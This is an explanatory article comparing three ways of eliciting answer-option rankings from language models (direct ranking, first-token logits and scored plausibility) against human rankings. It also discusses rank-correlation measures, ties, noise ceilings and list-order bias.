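# Eliciting rankings of answer options from language models: direct ranking, first-token logits and scored plausibility compared with human rankings

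## The task of ranking answer options, and three ways to ask a model for it

Ranking answer options means putting the candidate answers to a question in order, from the most fitting to the least. A large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues, can produce such a ranking for any multiple-choice question. Researchers mostly use these rankings to compare models with people. They collect people's judgements of the same options, turn them into a ranking, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

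There are three common ways to get a ranking of answer options from a model. One can ask for the ranking directly (direct ranking), sort the options by the scores the model computes for their letters (first-token logits), or have the model rate each option and then sort by the ratings (scored plausibility). These methods often give different rankings, even for the same model and question.

### Why the whole order matters

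The top answer is enough for an arithmetic problem, but a question about everyday life can have several plausible answers. If a wine glass falls, it very likely breaks, but it could bounce, for example if it lands on a trampoline. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024), which gives this example, examines what happens when a test forces such questions to have a single correct answer.

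One of the tests they examined was Social IQa, a set of 37,588 questions about social situations with three options each. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Social IQA* how crowd workers wrote the situations, the questions and the right answers. Some of the wrong options are right answers to a different question about the same situation, which makes them hard to dismiss. Other workers then picked the best of the three options. Sap and colleagues kept only the questions on which a majority agreed, and they counted the majority's choice as the correct answer regardless of the size of the majority.

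Palta and colleagues took 125 of these questions and another 125 from CommonsenseQA, a general-knowledge test with five options per question. They had people rate each option by itself, from 1 (impossible) through 3 (plausible) to 5 (very likely). In each sample, the option with the highest average rating differed from the official answer in 22.4% of questions. The second-best option averaged 2.88 on Social IQa and 3.23 on CommonsenseQA, so the typical second-best option is a fair answer. The worst option averaged 2.12 and 1.43, but right-or-wrong scoring does not distinguish it from the second-best.

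That also makes the test scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-4 (an early 2024 version) gave the official answer on 89.9% of the Social IQa questions where the ratings agreed with it, but on only 53.8% of those where they disagreed. The rate for people also fell, from 94.4% to 71.2%. Some of the model's "errors" on the questions where ratings and official answer disagreed must be answers that many people would defend.

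The same thing happens in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Careful annotators often choose different labels for the same pair of sentences, a pattern known as human label variation. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the order of the labels is a more stable target for a model than the exact share of people who chose each one. They compared four groups of annotators, two at a time, on 15 items that all four had labelled. The shares were identical in 2.2% of the 90 comparisons (2) and the order was identical in 43.3% (39).

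The order of the labels is more stable than their shares, partly because three labels have only 13 possible orders, including ties, while their shares can take an almost unlimited number of values. Even so, the order changed in more than half of the comparisons.

Some measures of a model's performance score only its top answer, while others score the whole order. *PRobELM* (2024), a benchmark on which models rank scenarios by plausibility, reports both accuracy, which depends only on the scenario in first place, and a measure that rewards placing more plausible scenarios higher throughout the list. The whole order can also expose faults that the top answer does not reveal. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the words people supply to fill a gap in a sentence with a model's ranking of those words. The two orders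 correlate at 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the model consistently ranks people's common answers too low.

### Tokens, logits and two kinds of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of text split up by software. A common word is usually one token, a rare word several, and an option letter such as "A" normally one. The text a user gives the model is called the prompt. From the prompt, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

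A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. If only the letters A, B and C matter, and their logits are zA, zB and zC, then

p(A) = exp(zA) / (exp(zA) + exp(zB) + exp(zC))

and likewise for B and C. Logits of 1, 3 and 2 give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Softmax never changes the order, so sorting by logits, by probabilities or by the logarithms of the probabilities gives the same ranking.

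The model writes a reply one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the probabilities for the next. It usually chooses tokens at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

A model trained only on raw text continues a prompt but does not necessarily follow the instructions in it. Instruction tuning trains the model further to carry out requests, using examples of requests and good replies and often people's preferences between replies. Direct ranking and scored plausibility depend heavily on this tuning because both need a reply in a fixed form. Reasoning models are trained further still to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Their first token is usually part of the reasoning, not the answer, which affects any method that reads the first token.

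### One question about a test

A single item from Social IQa will serve as the running example. Ash redeemed themselves after retaking a test they had failed. How will Ash feel as a result? The options are A, relieved; B, accomplished; and C, proud. Palta and colleagues collected five ratings for each option:

| Option | Ratings from five people | Mean | Place in the human order |
|---|---|---|---|
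| A. relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 | 2 |
| B. accomplished | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 | 3 |
| C. proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 | 1 |

The human order is therefore "proud", "relieved", "accomplished". All three score above the "plausible" mark, and with so few raters, the gap between "relieved" and "accomplished" is weak evidence of a real difference. The official answer is one of those two, so a model that answered "proud" would be marked wrong even though the raters also ranked it first.

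Chen and colleagues gave the item to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model's written reasoning included a case for each option: "relieved" fits because passing would lift the worry left by the failure, "accomplished" suits success after effort, and "proud" is close to "accomplished" but has more to do with self-esteem. Because redemption probably meant that Ash had worked hard, the model chose "accomplished", the option people had ranked last.

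It would be hard to call that a mistake, given a mean rating of 3.6. But the prompt asked for only one answer and R1 gave only one, so we don't know whether it would have ranked "proud" second or third. Without that, we can't measure how far its ranking is from the human one.

### What each method asks and returns

In May 2025, Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on natural language inference, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. They used three small instruction-tuned models as judge models, meaning the models that produce the rankings. The methods' relative performance varied by dataset, but the prompts are simple enough to try on Ash.

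For direct ranking, the prompt contains the situation, the question and all three lettered options. It instructs the model to rank the options "from best to worst based on relevance and appropriateness" and to output only the letters, whose order gives the ranking.

The first-token logit method uses an ordinary exam question. The prompt has the same situation, question and options, but asks for the most appropriate answer, starting with a single letter. The researcher ignores the written reply and looks up the logits the model computed for A, B and C as the reply's first token.

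Scored plausibility uses three prompts, one for each option. Each prompt contains the situation, the question and the option without its letter, and leaves out the other two options. It asks the model to rate the option with a whole number from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researcher then sorts the options by their scores.

The replies in this table are invented, to show what form they take and how they become an order:

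| Method | Options in each prompt | Request | Reply or reading | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | all three | rank them | C A B | proud, relieved, accomplished |
| First-token logits | all three | choose the best | A: 1, B: 3, C: 2 | accomplished, proud, relieved |
| Scored plausibility | one | rate it from 1 to 5 | 4, then 4, then 5 | proud, then the other two tied |

Three options scored in whole numbers on a five-point scale can easily tie, whereas two logits are almost never exactly equal. The methods also differ in how directly they obtain the lower places. In direct ranking, the model has to place every option. With first-token logits, it only has to choose the best one, so second and third place are by-products of that choice and may not reflect how well each option fits.

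The use of letter scores owes much to opinion research. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Survey questions have no correct answer, and the aim was to compare each model's distribution of opinion with that of Americans. They converted the log-probabilities of the answer letters into probabilities that add up to 1, leaving out the option of refusing to answer and every other possible continuation. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of scores and sort them when they need a ranking.

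Scored plausibility comes from the human ratings collected by Palta and colleagues. They took their five-point scale from earlier work on commonsense inference and gave the rating task to models as well as people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) later used the same scale to test whether arguments for or against an answer shift the ratings that people and models give. Chen and colleagues cite no earlier work for direct ranking, which simply asks the model to rank the options.

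### Options together or one at a time

Direct ranking and first-token logits show the model all the options together, while scored plausibility shows them one at a time. Psychologists have studied the same distinction in people. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) call the two modes joint and separate evaluation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, and review cases in which people's preferences reverse between them. For example, people who see only one set of dinnerware value 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but people who see both sets together prefer the larger one.

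Palta and colleagues give a reason to judge the plausibility of each answer separately. An answer's plausibility should depend on the situation, the question and the answer itself, not on the other options. On this view, "relieved" should get the same rating whether it is listed with "proud" or "hungry". An option such as "none of the above" is an exception.

Choosing well often means comparing the options, and Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, point out that a model cannot do this if it sees only one candidate at a time. "Proud" and "accomplished" are close in meaning, and a judge that sees both has a reason to consider how they differ. Showing the options together also takes less computation, because the model runs once per question instead of once per option. However, the letters and the order of the list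 can then influence the result. *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) describes both arrangements and settles on joint presentation as the more reliable.

Showing a model the answer options together or separately can change which model scores higher. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmarking project, tested both formats on OpenBookQA, a set of school-science questions. With the options shown separately, Meta's OPT model and an early Anthropic model scored almost the same, at 44.6% and 44.4% correct. With the options shown together, OPT fell to 30.9% and the Anthropic model rose to 69.6%. These figures can't be used to predict how today's judge models behave, because both models are obsolete and the separate format compared the probabilities of the answers' wording rather than ratings from 1 to 5.

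Human reference rankings also depend on whether annotators see the options together. Palta and colleagues had some annotators rate each option separately and asked others to pick the best one from the full set. The majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of questions, while the option with the highest separate rating matched it in 77.6%. A closer match was to be expected on Social IQa, because its official answers also came from people who saw all the options.

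In the Ash example, the human order comes from fifteen ratings by fifteen different people, because no annotator rated more than one option of the same question. None of them compared "proud" with "relieved". Scored plausibility also has the model judge each option separately. Direct ranking asks it to compare the options, which no annotator did, and that difference alone could cause a mismatch with the human order. Comparing the three methods cannot isolate the effect of presentation either, because scored plausibility also changes the question from which answer is best to how plausible one answer is.

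## Human rankings and how agreement with them is measured

In the datasets that Chen and colleagues used, each person chose a label or rated an option rather than ranking the options, and researchers combined many of these judgements into a ranking. How they combined them affects what the ranking means and how closely any model could match it.

### Counting votes

The simplest method is to count how many people chose each label. MNLI, a large collection of English sentence pairs for natural language inference, has five votes per pair in its development set, the part used for testing while a model is being built. To create ChaosNLI, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new votes for each of 1,599 of these pairs, 1,514 pairs from the older SNLI collection and 1,532 items from a related task.

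Nie and colleagues used MNLI and SNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Five votes are a poor guide to wider opinion on such pairs. When 100 new annotators labelled them, the most popular label changed for 31.8% of the MNLI pairs and 25.0% of the SNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted three to two for entailment, and the new ones voted 93 to 7 for neutral. If only 7% of people favour entailment, five random annotators will give it a majority about three times in a thousand. That is rare for a single pair, but Nie and colleagues selected split votes from a development set of about 10,000, which made such cases more likely to appear in their sample.

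The study measured disagreement, so it could not use disagreement to spot careless annotators. Instead, it mixed in test pairs that more than 95% of people had labeled the same way, and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of them right. The remaining annotators were about 92% accurate, so roughly one vote in twelve may be a slip even when the answer is clear. These slips matter most for the lower ranks. One MNLI pair received 94 votes for entailment, 5 for neutral and 1 for contradiction. Entailment clearly ranks first, but the order of the other two labels depends on six votes that could all be slips.

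*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used fewer annotators but collected more information from each. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI and wrote a reason for each label. They could choose more than one label, or answer "I don't know". At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. For 129 of the 878 labels, none of the annotators who had chosen the label still accepted their own reason. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count these as errors and the rest as real human label variation.

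Removing errors can change the ranking. In one example, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement says that they can cost as much as $5. Neutral got two votes, and entailment and contradiction got one each. The annotators who had chosen entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasons, so removing those labels leaves only neutral. But two of the three other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, so by their judgement contradiction should rank second.

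A common measure of agreement between annotators is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In VariErr NLI, alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the annotators removed labels they no longer accepted. It rose to 0.69 when only labels accepted by at least two of the other three annotators were kept. Part of that last increase is automatic, because this step removes the labels that people dispute.

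Vote counts have a more basic limitation as rankings because, when each person chooses one label, they show how many people put an option first rather than how well it fits. Suppose a hundred people all think "proud" is the best answer to the question about Ash and "relieved" is a close second. "Relieved" gets no votes and ties for last with any nonsensical options on the list. Letting annotators choose several labels, as in VariErr NLI, reduces this problem.

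Chen and colleagues averaged the votes from MNLI, ChaosNLI and VariErr NLI to get one human ranking per pair. If the three datasets have equal weight, one VariErr vote counts as much as 25 ChaosNLI votes. If all votes have equal weight, the ChaosNLI votes almost entirely determine the ranking.

### Rating options and picking the best one

A second-best option can get a high rating even if nobody prefers it. Palta and colleagues collected 5,000 ratings, five for each of the 1,000 options in their 250 questions. They also asked five people per question to pick the best option from the full set. If no option led by at least two votes, which happened for 56 questions, five more people answered.

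| | Social IQa | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, rating options separately | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Alpha, picking the best option | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Mean gap between first and second place | 1.10 points | 1.10 points |
| Mean gap between second and last place | 0.76 points | 1.80 points |
| Top-rated option differs from official answer | 22.4% | 22.4% |

People seem to agree more when they pick the best option than when they rate the options, but the two alphas measure different things. Two people can rank the options in the same order and still give different ratings, for example because one is less willing to call something "very likely". That lowers the alpha for ratings but doesn't affect the choice of the best option. Palta and colleagues suspect that agreement is lower on Social IQa because social situations are harder to judge than general knowledge.

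The two tasks must have led to different answers in at least 9% of questions, since the majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% and the top-rated option matched it in only 77.6%. People who saw the full question agreed less about the best answer when the top two ratings were close.

First and second place are an average of 1.10 points apart on a five-point scale, but the gap varies a lot between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. The average probably overstates the true gap, because the option with the highest average rating is often one whose raters happened to be generous. The lower places are closer together. On CommonsenseQA, the 1.80 points between second and last place cover three steps, or an average of 0.60 points per step.

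Chance may also explain some of the 22.4% of questions on which the top-rated option and the official answer differ. On Social IQa, the official answers averaged 3.86 and the top-rated options 3.98. This 0.12 difference comes entirely from the questions on which they disagree, so the official answer was only about half a point behind on those questions. The gap on CommonsenseQA is slightly smaller. In the question about Ash, the difference between "relieved" (4.2) and "accomplished" (3.6) has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.9 points. When ratings vary that much, five raters per option can't reliably detect a half-point difference.

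Still, noise is probably not the whole explanation. Palta and colleagues read all the questions on which the two differed and found an obvious problem with most of them, usually ambiguity or a poor fit between question and answers. People who saw the full question also chose the official answer less often on these questions, and random errors in other people's ratings would not cause that on their own.

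### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of options at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same option ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n options,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the distance between an option's places in the two rankings instead. If d is that distance for each option,

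ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A Social IQa question has three options, which form three pairs, so without ties tau can take only four values: 1, 0.33, −0.33 and −1. Rho can be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A CommonsenseQA question has five options, which allow eleven values of tau, so a single question is more informative than one from Social IQa.

Because tau has so few possible values on each question, researchers have to average it over many questions, and models that behave very differently can have the same average. A mean tau of 0.5 on three-option questions could come from a model that gets three quarters of the orders exactly right and completely reverses the rest, or from one that gets a quarter exactly right and swaps two neighbouring options in all the others.

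Neither Kendall's tau nor Spearman's rho gives extra weight to first place. The human order for Ash is "proud", "relieved", "accomplished". A model that swaps the first two gets the same scores as one that swaps the last two, a tau of 0.33 and a rho of 0.5, even though only the first model gets the best answer wrong. A researcher who cares about the best answer therefore also needs to measure accuracy on it.

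### Ties

Suppose a model rates "relieved" 4, "accomplished" 4 and "proud" 5. These ratings match the human ranking in placing "proud" above each of the others, which gives two concordant pairs. The third pair is tied, so it is neither concordant nor discordant. Tau is (2 − 0)/3, or 0.67. The tie alone keeps tau below 1, since the model put no pair in the wrong order.

A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties. It replaces the denominator with √(H × M), where H is the number of pairs that the human ranking does not tie and M is the number that the model's does not tie:

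τ-b = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

Rho also has two versions, which can differ when options tie. "Relieved" and "accomplished" share second and third place, so each normally gets the average rank of 2.5. Each is then half a place from its human rank, so Σd² is 0.5 and the formula above gives 1 − 3/24 = 0.875. That formula is a shortcut, exact only without ties. Rho is properly the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks, which is 0.866 here. The shortcut's result also depends on how the tied options are numbered, and falls to 0.75 if both get rank 2 or both get rank 3.

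The same answer from one model can score 0.67, 0.82, 0.866 or 0.875 depending on the formula, so readers can't interpret a score labeled only "tau" or "rho" with confidence. Chen and colleagues give the formulas for uncorrected tau and shortcut rho. They also average the ranks from three runs, which can break ties. For example, if the model rates "accomplished" 3 instead of 4 in one of the three runs, the average rank of "accomplished" drops below that of "relieved". In direct ranking, options the model leaves out tie for last place.

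It is not obvious which version is fairest. If the model broke its tie by tossing a coin, it would match the human order half the time, for a tau of 1, and swap the last two options the other half, for a tau of 0.33. The average is 0.67, which is also the uncorrected tau for the tie. Tau-b gives the tie 0.82, so a model scores higher on average by leaving the options tied than by guessing. This favors scored plausibility, which often produces ties, over first-token logits, which almost never do.

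Human rankings can also contain ties. In one ChaosNLI example, the text describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, and the statement says the person is falling to safety with it. Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral. A method that never produces ties can score at most 0.67 on this example with uncorrected tau, or 0.82 with tau-b.

If a model gives every option the same rating, tau-b and the correlation of ranks are undefined because both would require dividing by zero. Uncorrected tau is 0. The shortcut formula for rho gives 0.5 if all three options get the average rank, even though the model has not ranked anything. Researchers who drop the questions with undefined coefficients keep only those on which the model rated some options differently, which can overstate agreement with the human rankings for a model that often gives equal ratings.

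### Measures that use the numbers themselves

Tau and rho depend only on the order of the options. Other measures compare the vote shares or the ratings directly. In the first three definitions, P is the human distribution over the options and Q is the model's.

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P log(P/Q). It is 0 when the distributions are identical and infinite when the model gives zero probability to an option that someone chose.
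- Jensen-Shannon distance is √(½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M)), where M is the average of P and Q. It is always finite, and it is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.
- Total variation distance is ½Σ|P − Q|, the share of votes that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) is √(Σ(human rating − model rating)²/n). It measures the typical error in scale points and counts large errors more heavily.

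The next table applies some of these measures to four invented sets of ratings for Ash's question. The human means are 4.2 for "relieved", 3.6 for "accomplished" and 4.8 for "proud".

| Model ratings (relieved, accomplished, proud) | Tau | Tau-b | Rho, shortcut | Rho, correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 0.28 |
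| 2, 2, 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 1.88 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 | undefined | 0.53 |

The ratings in the first row are in the right order but have a larger error than those in the second row. The ratings in the third row are far too low, but no rank measure shows this. In the last row, the model does not distinguish between the options, yet its error is much smaller than in the third row.

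In real models, too, ratings can move closer to people's without matching their order better. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares people's and models' ratings of how strongly phrases such as "broad shoulders" suggest a gender. Instruction-tuned models generally had a lower RMSE against people's ratings than the same models before tuning, but their correlation with those ratings was not consistently higher.

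### The highest score a model could reach

A human ranking comes from a small sample of people, so even a model that perfectly predicted what people think on average would not match it exactly. The score such a model would get is called the noise ceiling.

For ratings, the calculation starts from reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the things being rated. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

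kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*SCRIBE* (2026) uses the square root of this value as the ceiling, because that root is the correlation between a k-person average and the true values. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), for example, people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the ceiling was 0.737, so the model's correlation of 0.262 was about 35% of the ceiling.

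This calculation can be applied roughly to the ratings from Palta and colleagues. Krippendorff's alpha is close to the reliability of one rating if it weights disagreements by squared distance on the scale. On that assumption, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.81 on Social IQa and 0.90 on CommonsenseQA, so the ceilings are 0.90 and 0.95.

Those ceilings apply to the options of all the questions pooled together. Ordering the options within one question is harder than telling a likely answer to one question from an impossible answer to another. Suppose the mean ratings for Ash's question exactly match those of the whole population. A new panel of the same size would still reverse "relieved" and "accomplished" about a quarter of the time, and put "relieved" above "proud" about one time in six. A model that gave the true order would average a tau of only about 0.7 against such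 panels. Ash's options have unusually close ratings, so the ceiling for most questions should be higher, but a model still couldn't average a tau of 1.

For votes, Nie and colleagues measured the noise directly by having a second group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each part of ChaosNLI. On the MNLI part, the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two groups was 0.07, compared with 0.30 between the human votes and an even split over the three labels. The two groups had the same most popular label for 86% of the MNLI pairs and 94% of the SNLI pairs. A perfect model could do slightly better than the second group, because the comparison between two groups contains the sampling error of both.

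The number of annotators needed depends on the measure. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on ChaosNLI with different numbers of votes per item. About 10 votes gave most of the possible improvement in matching the vote shares, but learning which items people disagree about most took 20 to 50. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found that, for emotion labels, the estimated ceiling also depends on the statistical method. Its solution is to report a range unless a claim holds under the least favourable estimate.

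A lower standard is for a model to agree with the group as well as a typical person does. In the study of gendered descriptions, models often met or exceeded this standard for the categories "woman" and "non-binary person". But one person's ratings are much noisier than a group average, so a model can agree with the group better than a typical rater does and still be well below the noise ceiling. Most of the data on answer options here doesn't allow this comparison, because no individual ranked the options. Palta's raters each saw one option per question, and ChaosNLI's annotators each chose one label.

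More raters would reduce some of the noise but not remove every disagreement. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of disagreement in VariErr NLI. Departures from the consensus label depended more on the sentence pair (standard deviation 0.74) than on the annotator (0.30) or the round of labelling (0.22). When they judged each label by whether the annotator who gave it later accepted it, the annotator mattered far more (1.19) than the pair (0.05), although estimates from four people are shaky. If a sentence pair is ambiguous, a larger group will measure the split more precisely, but the top two labels may still be almost tied.

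Human judgements can also change with what people read first. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, arguments for an answer raised its average plausibility rating and arguments against it lowered the rating.

### Ranks or exact values

Chen and colleagues argue for ranks from the 15 sentence pairs mentioned earlier. The four groups of annotators labelled these pairs for MNLI, ChaosNLI, VariErr NLI and LiveNLI. LiveNLI is a set of 122 MNLI pairs for which Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected at least ten labels per pair, with explanations. The groups' label shares were identical in 2.2% of the comparisons, while the order of the labels was identical in 43.3%.

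We can infer little about people from the first figure, because identical shares are often impossible. Five votes give shares in steps of 20%, and four votes give shares in steps of 25%, so the two can match only if both groups are unanimous. The original MNLI annotators were split on all of these pairs. Unless a VariErr annotator chose more than one label, the two datasets could not have matched even if their annotators came from populations with the same mix of views.

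If two groups always agreed on the top label and ordered the other two at random, their rankings would match half the time, so a match rate of 43.3% doesn't show that the lower places are stable. This figure is also very uncertain because the six comparisons from each of the 15 pairs are not independent. If the six tend to match or differ together, the plausible range is about 18% to 68%.

Ranks are also unstable when options are nearly tied. In one ChaosNLI item, 48 people chose the first explanation of a story and 52 chose the second. If three people had switched from the second to the first, the order would have reversed, but each share would have changed by only three percentage points. When the gaps are large, ranks are stable and usually lead to the same conclusion as the shares.

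A better argument for ranks is that distance measures can reward a model for having no opinion. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, measured how far several distributions were from ChaosNLI's 100 votes on 341 sentence pairs:

| Distribution | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five MNLI votes | 1.242 | 0.281 | 0.295 |
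| VariErr NLI votes | 3.604 | 0.282 | 0.296 |
| Equal shares for all labels | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.350 |

Equal shares come much closer to the hundred votes than a small group's real votes do when the measure is KL divergence. Small groups often give a label no votes, which makes the divergence infinite if any of the hundred chose that label. Replacing each zero with a small number makes the divergence finite but still large, and the result depends on the number used. The real votes come slightly closer on the other two measures. A rank measure would give equal shares no credit, or no defined score, because they contain no order.

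Chen and colleagues also object that vote shares assume a closed world, in which exactly one of the listed options is right. Shares must add up to 1, so more support for one option means less for the others. But people sometimes accept several answers or none, and VariErr's annotators gave 331 "I don't know" responses that don't fit into the shares of three labels.

People found all three answers to Ash's question plausible, giving them mean ratings of 4.2, 3.6 and 4.8. Dividing each mean by their total gives shares of 33%, 29% and 38%, which makes the public look divided. Ratings of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6 would give the same shares, although they would mean that all three answers were close to impossible. Ranks avoid the false impression of a divided public, but they don't distinguish these two cases, because the order is the same in both. Only the original ratings show whether the option ranked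 first is a good answer.

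## Direct ranking: asking the model to order the options

Direct ranking needs the least calculation of the three methods, because the model's reply is already a ranking. But that ranking can change when the prompt lists the same options in a different order.

### From prompt to ranking

For natural language inference, Chen and colleagues changed the wording of the direct-ranking prompt slightly. They asked the model to order the options from most to least appropriate, and always listed entailment as A, neutral as B and contradiction as C.

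The final ranking orders the options by their average rank over three runs. Suppose the replies for Ash were C A B, C A B and A C B. "Proud" (C) would have ranks of 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33. "Relieved" (A) would average 1.67 and "accomplished" (B) 3, so the final order would be "proud", "relieved", "accomplished".

When missing options are tied for last place, a model can get a respectable average by naming only its top choice. A reply of just "C" puts "proud" above both other options, as people did, and ties the rest, for an uncorrected tau of 0.67. On a five-option question, naming only the right top choice gives 0.4. It therefore helps to know how many replies were complete.

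Even a complete reply doesn't show how far apart the options are. "C A B" could mean that "relieved" is almost as good as "proud" or that it is nearly impossible. The prompt also gives the model no way to mark a tie, so the model has to put entailment or neutral first even for the parachute example, on which a hundred people split evenly. Averaging over runs recovers some of this information, since average ranks of 1.33 and 1.67 are closer than ranks of 1 and 2. But if two options only swap neighbouring places, three runs can't produce a tie, because one order must occur in at least two of them.

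### Incomplete and malformed lists

Early attempts at direct ranking often failed because the models' replies were unusable. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) describes models that ranked only some of the documents in a list or refused the task. With FLAN-UL2, a Google model, very few replies were usable. *RankLLM* (2025), a software package for ranking search results, classifies faulty replies as having the wrong format, repeated items or missing items.

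Newer models still make such errors, though less often. *SortBench* (2025), a test of how well models sort lists, needed fifteen special parsers to read replies in the wrong format. Many replies lacked a closing bracket or added an explanation after the list, and DeepSeek R1 used a wide variety of formats. Extra words are especially risky when letters stand for the options. In the reply "A sensible order is C B A", the first "A" is an article, but a simple parser would read it as option A ("relieved") and move that option from last place to first.

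*Likert or Not* (2025) reports more format errors when models ranked a list than when they gave a single score. The study retried up to three times, then put any missing item last. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, prevented such errors by letting the model choose only among letters it had not yet used, so every list was complete. However, a model that would otherwise have refused or lost track of the options still produces a normal-looking ranking under this method.

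### Rankings that depend on the order of the list

Listing the options in a different order should not change how the model ranks them. Permutation consistency measures how close the model comes to this. The researcher gives the model the same options in several orders, calculates Kendall's tau between every two of the resulting rankings, and averages the results. A value of 1 means the order of the list had no effect. Two rankings with a tau of τ disagree on a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of the option pairs, so a consistency of 0.6 means that the rankings disagree on one pair in five, on average.

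A single ranking can't contradict itself. If "proud" is above "relieved" and "relieved" is above "accomplished", then "proud" is above "accomplished". Several rankings of the same options can contradict each other, however, and sometimes no overall order fits them. The simplest case is a model that just repeats the list it receives:

| Order in the prompt | Model's ranking |
|---|---|
| relieved, accomplished, proud | relieved, accomplished, proud |
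| accomplished, proud, relieved | accomplished, proud, relieved |
| proud, relieved, accomplished | proud, relieved, accomplished |

"Relieved" is above "accomplished" in two of the three rankings, "accomplished" is above "proud" in two, and "proud" is above "relieved" in two. These majorities form a cycle, so whichever option is placed first, another option is above it in two of the three rankings. Any two of the rankings agree on one pair and disagree on two, which gives a permutation consistency of −0.33.

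Chen and colleagues describe running each prompt three times but don't mention reshuffling the options between runs. Averaging the runs reduces sampling noise but can't reveal or remove any effect of the list order. If a judge model tends to keep the order it receives, it will favour entailment on every sentence pair, because entailment always comes first.

### How large the effect is

Most measurements come from recommendation, where a model ranks products for a user. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B a list of films or books that a user had liked and asked it to rank a list of candidates. They compared its rankings when the candidates were listed in one order, in reverse and in random orders. The films came from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

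| Items in the list | Films, reversed | Films, shuffled | Books, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

Reversing the list changed the order of about one pair of films in six with 10 films, and more than one in four with 30. Random sampling explains only a small part of this. When the model received the same list several times, for one set of ten-film lists, its rankings had an average tau of 0.90. Reversing those lists lowered the average tau to 0.63.

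In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (August 2026) removed sampling by taking each ranking from the model's scores for the candidates' markers instead of from written text. Only the order of the list could then change the result. Three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, a rough measure of model size) ranked every list in 20 random orders. With 25 items per list, permutation consistency was 0.58 to 0.64 for films and 0.62 to 0.70 for books.

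They also looked for the single order that best fitted all 20 rankings of a list. For films, this order conflicted with 11% to 14% of the pairwise preferences. In the example of the model that repeats its list, even the best order conflicts with 44%. The real rankings therefore mostly scattered around a common order, which supports averaging them.

They also divided the list into beginning, middle and end, and measured how often one item ranked above another for each combination of the two items' positions. For films, the highest and lowest rates differed by about 0.5 on average. That probably overstates the effect of position, because 20 shuffles spread over nine combinations leave only about two rankings for each.

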